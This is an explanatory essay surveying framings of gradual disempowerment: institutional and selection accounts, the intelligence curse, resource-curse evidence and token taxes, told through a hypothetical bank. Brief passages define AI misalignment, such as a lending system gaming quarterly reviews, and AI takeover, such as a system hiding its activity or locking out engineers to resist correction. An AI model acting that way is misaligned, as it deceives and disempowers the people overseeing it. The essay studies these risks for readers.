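# Framings of the gradual loss of human control to AI

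## What gradual loss of control means and what a framing does

Gradual loss of human control to AI is the possibility that people hand so many tasks and decisions to AI that they can no longer steer their societies, although no machine seizes power. It is usually called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) for the slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation in them.

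Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk described AI systems taking control rapidly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts those scenarios with a newer class in which disruptions accumulate. People who write about the slow version agree more about where it ends than about what causes it. Some blame institutions that stop needing people. Others blame competition that rewards whoever delegates most, agreements that nobody can enforce, skills that people stop practising, or harms that began before AI. The disagreement matters because each explanation points to a different remedy, and a remedy for the wrong cause may do nothing.

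### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler applied Darwin's then new theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper dated 13 June 1863. Butler wrote that machines were improving faster than any animal ever had, and that people were making the improvements. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people: well kept, probably better off than before, and no longer in charge. The letter does not predict a revolt.

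Nearly a century later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about the speed of machines. He wrote in a 1960 article in *Science* that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought the worry to machine learning in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, calls the essay a precursor of the present thesis because in it humanity goes "out with a whimper" once human reasoning can no longer compete with AI. Collins considers the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues central to the literature. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people.

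### What it is to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define it briefly as the ability to "set and get goals". More exactly, a person is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. So nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which no player can reliably win.

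Under this definition, control has four requirements. For example, if a bank wants to lend at a profit, its board must be able to set and change its lending policy. The bank also needs a working loop in which staff gather information about applicants, decide, pay out, and notice what happens next. It needs a wide enough range of responses for the situations it meets, from a fraud ring to a recession (cyberneticians call this requisite variety). Finally, the goals of its parts have to fit the goals of the whole. This last requirement can fail without any AI involved. Chin and colleagues mention Wells Fargo, the American bank whose critics accused it of rewarding staff so heavily for selling extra accounts that they opened fake ones.

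Control also depends on who has it and at what level. A single person runs the whole loop alone, so false information can be enough to break it. In 2023 a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, gave harmful advice to people seeking help. Anyone who followed the advice would still have been choosing and acting, but in a way that could harm them.

An organisation can lose control while every formal safeguard stays in place. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. The chief executive lost their job. According to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people had approved the campaign in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added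 the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval.

Humanity is a stranger case because it has no central authority and nobody designed its control loop. Yet it has sometimes acted together. For example, scientists saw the ozone layer thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues think that loss of control at this level can come from many local delegations, often sensible ones, whose effects compound.

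Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when fabricated evidence reaches a court faster than the court can examine it. People also lose control constantly, for example when they miss a train or their government loses an election. The paper accepts this and says that what matters is whether a failure is recoverable. But "loss of control" in this sense covers everything from a nuisance to the end of human self-government, so people can't judge how worried to be from the phrase alone.

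A narrower definition of human control is more useful for questions about whole societies. Human control is people's practical ability, alone or through institutions, to set goals, challenge decisions and reverse them. The word "practical" excludes authority that exists only on paper.

### A bank that hands over its lending

At a hypothetical bank, an AI system spends its first years reading each loan application and suggesting an answer, and a loan officer decides. The suggestions are good. Around the fourth year, the bank lets the system's answer take effect unless an officer overrides it the same day. Officers override it less and less, partly because they have more applications to get through and partly because their overrides usually turn out to be wrong. By the tenth year, the system uses thousands of signals to set the size, price and terms of every loan, and no employee can check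 its decisions. Employees can read the explanations it generates but cannot tell whether these give the real reasons.

A bank's board still approves a lending policy every spring, but an AI system now decides who gets credit. No one proposed at any meeting that people should stop making these decisions. The system has always followed its instructions, defaults have fallen, and most applicants get an answer in seconds. Rival banks have made the same change at about the same pace.

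The early stages of gradual loss of control can already be seen. Chin and colleagues cite credit scoring and loan approval among the areas where AI already makes decisions, with gains in quality and efficiency. They call the slide of human review into rubber-stamping the "Schufa slip", after the German credit bureau Schufa.

The bank's officers lost control over individual loans at about the time the default changed. A rejected applicant can appeal, but only to someone who cannot check the system's answer. Whether the bank itself has lost control is harder to judge. It still achieves its goal of profitable lending, but it has mostly lost the ability to pursue a different one. If the board decided to favour borrowers with thin credit histories, it could issue the instruction but would have no independent way of telling whether the system had followed it.

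### Relative, absolute and permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people hold a shrinking share of influence but may live well. The share of national income that goes to human labour falls towards zero, while people draw an income from capital, government transfers or a universal basic income. Economic growth looks excellent, but more and more of it serves purposes that no person chose. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce and share more art than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

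In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their own basic interests. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop supplying costly things that only humans need. Such an economy could still be rich in entertainment and other goods that cost little to make.

Almost everyone would call the absolute version a catastrophe, but it is debatable whether the relative version is one. Kulveit and colleagues count the relative version as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. Someone who cares mainly about welfare could reply that Butler's contented dogs have little reason to complain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concede in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that calling such an outcome existential requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose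 interests count.

A severe loss of control is not necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not meet that test. They use *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, for how much effective influence people have at a given time, and *Q* for the probability that people keep or regain that influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. They provide no way of measuring either quantity, but the distinction is useful. If *H* is low and *Q* is high, people have little influence now but will probably regain it. Even a low *Q* is only a forecast, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

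Klarna, a payments company, is an example of a recoverable loss. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Chin and colleagues recount that service on unusual cases then got worse, and the company started hiring people again. It could do that because customers complained, managers listened, and people who knew the work were still looking for jobs. The invented bank in its tenth year might have none of these conditions. Whether its loss is permanent depends on facts outside the bank, such as whether any lender still trains people to judge a loan and whether a regulator could force a change.

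The same caution applies to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people use AI assistants and examines what it calls situational disempowerment, which happens to one user in one situation. Deferring to an assistant counts only when it leaves the user with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. The study treats the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent and structural, with important systems excluding people and leaving them fewer ways to act on their values.

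Some risk researchers use nearly the same words for a different process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual or accumulative loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment does not require a critical event, and the paper's worked example does not include one either. In that example, AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford to live.

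### Misalignment, takeover and concentrated power

Three neighbouring dangers often turn up in the same discussions, and small changes to the bank's story produce each of them.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The bank's system would be misaligned if the bank had asked for sound loans but the system had learned to produce loans that only look sound at the quarterly review. Kulveit and colleagues extend "alignment" to whole economies and states, meaning how well these satisfy what people want. In this sense, a society could gradually become misaligned even if every AI system in it did what its operator asked.

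In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes, and writers usually picture this as sudden. For the bank story to be a takeover, the bank's system would have to resist correction, perhaps by hiding its activity or locking out the engineers. The system does not do this in the story, and gradual disempowerment does not require it.

Power concentration means that a few people gain control at the expense of everyone else. If the bank's owner could secretly tell the system whom to refuse, borrowers would be no freer than before, but a human would be in charge. The two kinds of loss can happen together, since one group may lose control to another while both lose it to systems neither understands. Chin and colleagues stress that control is not always zero-sum, so several parties can lose it at once.

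### How a framing works

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), a paper in communication research, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side.

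What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same two options were worded in terms of deaths, 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. Entman adds that a frame in a text may not affect readers, because much depends on what they already believe.

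Two accounts of the bank can agree on every event and still differ on all four points. An auditor might say that the problem is that staff can no longer judge a loan, that the cause is years of relying on the system, that managers were negligent, and that officers should go back to deciding some cases by hand. An economist might say that the problem is a race in which no bank can risk slowing down, that the cause is the lack of a rule binding all banks, that no particular manager is much to blame, and that the regulator should set a common limit. The auditor's remedy would do little about the race, because a bank that kept its officers in practice would bear the cost alone and might lose business to the others.

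In the disease experiment, though, Kahneman and Tversky changed only the words, while the auditor and the economist make different causal claims, and evidence can count against either. Whether an account of gradual disempowerment is right therefore doesn't depend on whether it persuades people, and the two need separate tests.

David Krueger, one of the six authors of the 2025 paper, made a related point in 2026. Krueger thinks that the paper did two jobs which readers, and Krueger too, have tended to run together: it introduced a concept, and it argued that the thing could happen and would be catastrophic. Someone can find the concept clear and the argument weak. Krueger then set out ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment or arguing for it, here in paraphrase:

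1. AI companies aim to automate all human labour, and people drop out of one role after another.
2. Companies and governments do not care about people for their own sake, and have looked after them because people were useful.
3. Capitalism already treats people as disposable, and AI takes this further.
4. Today's crises share a root in bad collective decision-making, a view that some call the "meta-crisis".
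5. Information technology favours whatever organisations can measure and standardise, and helps money and influence feed on each other.
6. Evolution favours whoever hands more power to AI, and in the end favours the AI.
7. Delegation has no natural limit, because competition pushes people to use capable systems that they do not trust.
8. The pursuit of means, such as money, crowds out the ends they were meant to serve. (Krueger calls this Moloch, after a well-known essay.)
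9. Handing power over and having it seized lie on a spectrum, with recklessness and negligence in between.
10. People lose their own abilities by deferring to AI.

The ten items differ in kind, and some overlap. The first mostly describes the process, the ninth relates it to AI takeover, and the points about evolution, limitless delegation and Moloch all depend on competition. Krueger also does not endorse them equally. Krueger considers the indifference of companies and governments to be basically the main argument of the 2025 paper. Krueger includes the loss of human ability because many people now think this is what gradual disempowerment means, but does not see how it would necessarily lead to total disempowerment.

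## The institutional account: institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that modern institutions treat people reasonably well because they need them. Employers pay decent wages because they need workers, and governments build schools and hold elections partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and a cooperative public. If AI can do what all these people do, the reasons for looking after them weaken.

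The 2025 paper makes six claims, which come down to four premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they depend on people's labour, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI will provide competitive substitutes for nearly everything that people contribute.
3. The less an institution depends on people, the weaker its incentive to serve them, and the less able they are to correct it.
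4. Economies, states and cultures influence one another, so they will tend to fail people together, and none of them can rescue the others.

If all four hold, gradual disempowerment follows.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. People do this explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also do it implicitly, without demanding anything, because institutions need them. An employer that needs healthy, educated staff, for example, has a reason to want health care and schools. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. With no such society to compare with ours, the claim that it matters more is also hard to test.

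The institutional account holds that even the worst regimes needed people, which gave those people some influence and limited how long a regime could last if it failed to meet their basic needs. It does not claim that existing institutions are just. Markets have supported human trafficking, and states have committed genocide.

### How an economy comes to need people less

About 60% of American output goes to workers, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. (The figures overlap because the first describes how income is paid out and the second how it is spent.) People therefore do most of the producing and buying. Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as an example. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mainly to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it mainly because somebody needs the customer's work too.

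Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate and why. If AI can do that too, displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to. Wages then stop being the main way people get money, and without redistribution on a scale never tried, people can buy less. Companies then have less reason to make what people want.

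Competition between firms speeds this up, but so do several other things. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay human workers at least the minimum wage, make social contributions and follow safety rules, but they have few such obligations when they use AI. And if students and firms expect AI to do accounting soon, students have little reason to study it and firms have little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of accountants then makes AI more necessary.

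People also lose their usual ways of pushing back. Strikers have little leverage over an employer that can replace them with AI overnight, and a boycott matters less when households account for less of a company's sales. If most workers find a company's business repugnant, the company can use AI instead of hiring them.

### How a state comes to need people less

The argument about states draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that relying on their subjects made rulers more responsive to them. Rulers who needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in their people and became democracies about two generations later.

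States depend on people most plainly for taxes, but they also need people to serve as police and soldiers. A government that mistreats the population it recruits them from risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks. States also depend on officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law, and on most people complying without coercion. If AI systems draft, interpret and enforce the rules, that discretion disappears, and the rules may become too complex for citizens to follow without an AI system of their own.

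David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He regards liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states with free and educated citizens had stronger economies and armies. On this view, a government that no longer gains from having such citizens may come to see them mainly as a burden.

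Workers could lose much of their leverage over a state that no longer depends on taxing their labour. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from taxes on labour. If a tenth of its workers stop working for a year, it loses 6 units. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, and the state still collects 100 units but only 6 come from labour. If a tenth of its workers stop, it loses 0.6 units. Even if all of them stopped, it would lose only 6, as much as it lost before when a tenth did. The real difference would probably be larger, because a strike in the first case would also cut company profits, while in the second AI might take over the strikers' work.

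The second state also has less financial reason to invest in people. A training programme that costs 1 unit and raises everyone's taxable earnings by 5% brings in 3 extra units of tax revenue in the first state but only 0.3 in the second, where it loses money.

But the effect depends on how labour's share falls. If total revenue grows to 1,000 units while labour still brings in 60, labour's share is again 6%, and a strike by a tenth of workers again costs 0.6% of revenue. But the training programme still returns 3 units for every 1 spent. A falling share is therefore enough to weaken strikers, but it does not by itself remove the incentive to invest in people. That incentive disappears only if people's earnings fall in absolute terms, or if the government can earn more by spending the same money on data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect earnings to fall eventually, and they include a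 simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an online essay series, from the point of view of whoever holds power. They argue that "powerful actors" (states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources) look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Silicon Valley companies, for example, offered engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. The intelligence curse is the loss of this incentive to look after people once AI can do the work.

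The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than their wealth would suggest. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. Its government can sell oil whether or not the population can read, so it gains little from building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI income to behave the same way.

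Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries rely on taxes from AI companies and their suppliers as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, which provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. For comparison, taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022.

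People sometimes argue that certain jobs are safe because customers will always prefer a human. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers, but they worry that nobody will have a reason to fund the schools, since the pupils will never earn enough to repay the cost.

They think AI could be worse than oil in two respects. Because oil runs out, even a comfortable oil monarchy has some reason to develop other industries and a workforce for them. AI does not run out, so a state that relies on it lacks that reason. An oil state also still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, whereas AI and robots could do those jobs.

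### What happened in countries with oil

This part of the argument can draw on evidence about the political resource curse, one of the most heavily studied claims in comparative politics. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis that Ross cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. Ross also found no authoritarian country with high oil and gas income per person that had successfully become democratic since 1960.

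Other findings in the review fit the intelligence curse less well. Oil most reliably keeps autocracies in place, and there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. The effect appears only after the 1970s, and most other minerals do not seem to have it. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism, which is awkward for Drago and Laine because they adopt a particular one (governments neglect people they do not need to tax) and not just the correlation.

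Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further and doubt that there is a general curse. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Ross measures oil wealth per person and therefore counts Mexico's as modest, so part of the dispute is about measurement. Smith and Waldner conclude that the political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, it disappears from their results once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. They think oil may have helped new democracies consolidate in some other places.

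Autocracies with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened each ruler felt, because a ruler who fears revolt uses public services to win support.

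Norway is the best-known exception. It has one of the highest standards of living in the world, and its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how the government brought the oil under political control by taking a large part in production itself and taxing the industry heavily. A Stanford study of the national oil company, Statoil, calls this process "messy and political" but finds that Norway's institutions were strong enough to restrain the company at a few important moments. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. International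 IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* reports several studies with similar findings, but cautions that problems of method in this literature make it hard to draw firm conclusions.

If AI income works like oil income, the research gives some reason for optimism about established democracies. It also suggests that autocracies would last longer, and that outcomes in other countries would depend heavily on the institutions they already had when the income began.

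The analogy to rentier states is loose, however. In the classic definition, foreigners pay the rents and the money goes straight to the government. AI income would go first to private companies, whose customers are often domestic, so a government would still have to tax it, and the companies might resist. Norway also still needs its people, because it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, and Norwegians staff its army, courts and ministries. Neither Norway nor Equatorial Guinea shows what a government does when it can replace its soldiers and civil servants as well as its taxpayers.

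### Can people live off what they own?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the data centres, robots and land even if nobody earned a wage. If AI systems are property and receive no pay, all income goes to the human owners of capital. Competition does not obviously change this, since an owner can let AI systems run a business without oversight and still keep the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, people could make more of them until those wages fell to the cost of running them, or could tax AI earnings at more than 50%.

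Davidson does not think this should reassure most people, because few of them own much capital. Davidson concludes that the economic argument points to extreme inequality among humans rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, had already answered this argument with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and dominated politics. The new industries needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have been ideally placed to benefit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players at best, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

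One reason Millidge gives is that the new wealth came from factories and railways, while the aristocrats owned farmland. Another is that they could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which started with a small loan and then financed themselves. Modern investors have the same difficulty, since an index fund does not include most start-ups. Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the example that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

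Another argument is that growth can steadily dilute existing owners' share of the economy. Suppose they lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth. After *n* rounds they hold 0.99^*n* of their original share, which is about half after 69 rounds and 37% after 100. Millidge thinks that in practice owners capture less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half of their share each time, they would hold under 1% of the original after seven rounds. With faster growth, these rounds would pass more quickly. The owners might still get richer as their share shrinks.

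The weak point in this reply is that the aristocrats lost out to industrialists, who were also human, so humanity's share did not change. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the value has to pass to AI systems that can hold property and reinvest it. Millidge admits that companies have little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of them, and recommends preventing such systems from emerging.

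Millidge's point about managers is stronger because it doesn't require AI systems to own anything. Shareholders rarely run the companies they own. They know far less than the managers, have many other investments, and usually step in only to stop the worst abuses. If AI systems manage a company faster than any human owner can follow, the owners may keep their shares and dividends while someone or something else decides what the company does. In that case, Davidson would be right about who receives the income but wrong to infer that the recipients control the economy.

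Duvenaud used the same example of the aristocracy when Wiblin raised the objection. He imagines a small remnant of humans who hold legal title to a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who neither contribute to it nor understand it. They would depend on others to respect their property rights. Duvenaud concedes that they might still collect a small rent forever, and says there is no "slam-dunk story" that they would lose it.

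### People whom states already support

States already spend large sums on people who produce little or nothing taxable, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This would be strange if institutions only looked after people who were useful to them.

Welfare states support people who do not work partly because those people have ties to workers. Children will grow up to work. Today's workers expect to grow old, and they vote for pensions with that in mind. People who cannot work may have relatives who work, pay taxes and would object to seeing them abandoned. Today's welfare states therefore do not show how a government would behave if almost everyone depended on it.

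That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people also support strangers out of compassion or a sense of justice, and constitutions and courts give those commitments some force. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions serve people *largely* because they need them, but nobody has measured how much of that service depends on need. If 90% of it does, losing that need would be disastrous, but a rich and democratic country might manage if only half does.

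Supporting people could also become very cheap. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers rich Americans giving just 1% of American billionaire wealth to foreigners. If that wealth doubled 16 times, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. Duvenaud also expects a long and pleasant period in which goods and services get cheaper, and places the danger later, when growth runs into a shortage of land or energy. By then, an acre that feeds one family could support millions of digital minds, and keeping it for the family might seem selfish.

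By that stage everyone might live on a state income. Duvenaud thinks this would make politics harsher, because people who create their own wealth don't make their neighbours poorer, whereas any group that got more of a fixed budget would leave less for the others. Each group would then have a reason to argue that others deserved less. Duvenaud allows that people might instead persuade the government to enlarge the budget, so this argument isn't decisive either.

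The case of Oman suggests that rulers will also support unproductive people out of fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this would last, because a government can later withdraw concessions it made under threat, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt less threatening.

### The shell game

Most of these objections assume that some other institution will keep working. An economist may say that if people can no longer earn a living, governments will redistribute the wealth. A political scientist may say that governments will do this because voters will insist. Others may say that voters will stay well informed and independent because people will still have the money to pay for the media they want. Kulveit has called this a shell game, in which each expert assumes that the solution lies in somebody else's field.

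Davidson objects that people will probably keep their influence over culture if they keep their wealth, because they will still be paying for culture. Their wealth in turn depends on a state that enforces property rights and taxes AI. Davidson doubts that the state's leaders would lose power, but accepts that they may stop serving most citizens. People outside the ruling group could then lose their wealth and, with it, their influence over culture.

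Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to expect institutions to fail together. First, any institution can influence the others. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes for decades. Second, institutions of every kind, including ministries, media companies and banks, face similar incentives to adopt AI. Third, Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to fix another's problems can overload it. If a government replaces lost wages with a state income, citizens stop financing it and depend on it for money, which gives it power over everyone's livelihood. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains control over what they see and hear.

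The argument is a good reason not to count on a rescue, but it doesn't rule one out. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, despite the industry's money. Norway's government controls a vast fortune and still answers to its voters. The claim that economies, states and cultures will fail together is the least tested of the four premises. The conclusion depends on it, because a single institution that stayed responsive to people could protect them from the others.

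### Taxing AI

If the problem begins when governments stop relying on taxes on people's wages, an obvious remedy is to tax whatever replaces those wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models. AI companies commonly bill for language models by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too.

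Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood to show why governments might need this. The most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If labour receives 60% of income and ε is, say, 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP. If labour receives 6%, the ceiling is about 6%, and no tax rate on wages could pay for a modern state.

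Collecting a token tax would be difficult. Companies could under-report their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts from outside. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard rate for the type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. The first two methods have unsolved technical problems, and a company that ran an open model on its own computers could escape the checks altogether. Irwin and colleagues also expect the United States and China to oppose such taxes, much as the United States opposed European taxes on digital services by threatening tariffs.

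A larger gap in the design is the exemption for businesses that use AI to produce something else. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would cover only final consumers. Taken strictly, the exemption would include much of the AI that replaces workers, such as a system a bank uses to decide loans.

Economists also disagree about how much a tax on AI would reduce output. In the computer model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), AI companies supply less when the government takes more of their excess profits, so the tax is "no longer free". Trammell thinks a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation.

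Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue but expect them to serve mostly as a stopgap. Companies gain more from avoiding a tax as it gets higher, and countries that decline to tax may grow faster. A token tax also doesn't make the government depend on people again. Its revenue comes from what consumers spend, but if those consumers live on a state income, the government is only taxing back its own money. The tax could still pay for that income while voters have enough influence to make it a legal right. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to act early for much the same reason.

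### What the labour market can show so far

The premise that AI will replace most of what people contribute is a forecast, and current data provide only indirect evidence about it. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which employment conditions worsened by 16% for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers were unaffected. This could happen if companies had begun to replace junior office staff, or if they had paused hiring while they worked out what AI could do.

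Even a clear fall in labour's share of income would not settle whether institutions are ceasing to need people. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but nobody looking at the figures in 1820 could have known they would. A few bad years for wages in the 2020s would be just as ambiguous. Good years would be too, since wages rise before they collapse in the model that Kulveit and colleagues present.

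*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives a range for the unemployment rate instead of a single figure. Of all the paper's results, this rate is the most sensitive to the assumptions. It depends on how many jobs AI destroys compared with how many new ones appear.

The institutional account depends on a link between being needed and being well treated, which none of these figures measures. To test that link, researchers would have to find out whether governments and companies spend less on people, or listen to them less, where people's work has lost the most value. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures of influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

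### The bank again

On the institutional account, the important change at the invented bank is that it needs fewer and fewer people. At the start, it needs loan officers to judge applications and households with steady wages to borrow. By the tenth year, it has largely stopped needing the officers. It still needs the households, and this protects them because a bank that treated them badly would lose business.

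Suppose that wages in the region then fall. The system, still following its instructions to lend profitably, rates households as poor risks and companies building data centres as excellent ones, so it lends less to households each year. The board could order it to favour households again, but that would reduce profits. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes a similar case in which a board overrules its AI systems and the share price plummets.

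The families might turn to their government, which could require the bank to lend to them or replace their lost income. Forty years earlier, most of the government's revenue came from people like them, but now it comes mainly from the companies that build the data centres, and those companies also want the loans. The families can still vote, and in a country with institutions as strong as Norway's, that may be enough to get the government to help them.

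Having loan officers decide some cases by hand would do little for these families, because a skilled officer with the same instructions would refuse them too. Under the institutional account, the remedy is to give the families a claim on the bank or the state that does not depend on their being profitable, such as a legal right to an income or shares that carry real control, and to do so while both institutions still need them.

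## The selection account: what spreads when AI outcompetes people

A bank's board could decide to keep lending to ordinary households after this stopped being profitable. According to the selection account, households could count on these loans only while such banks remained common. If less generous banks grew faster, they would eventually do most of the lending, even if no board changed its mind.

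The selection account rests on three claims. First, AI systems, the firms that use them and the ideas people hold about them differ in how much control they leave to people. Second, those that leave people less control spread faster. Third, neither laws, customer preferences nor anything else cancels this advantage. Few people would dispute the first claim, so the argument is mostly about which variants spread and whether people can change that.

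### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection does not require genes, or even living things. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that are enough for it to occur:

1. **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
2. **Inheritance:** later members resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. **Differential success:** some variants leave more copies or descendants than others.

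*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers as an example of selection. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. In 2022, Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer and moved to a new browser built on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

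Hendrycks, of the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, expects AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to meet the same conditions. Firms, armies and individuals will adapt agents to different purposes, so the agents will vary. Developers build new agents by modifying old ones, reusing training data and imitating competitors, so the new ones will resemble the old. Customers will keep the agents that serve them best, so developers will copy those agents more often.

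Hendrycks then argues, controversially, that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A male that cared for every cub would father fewer of his own.

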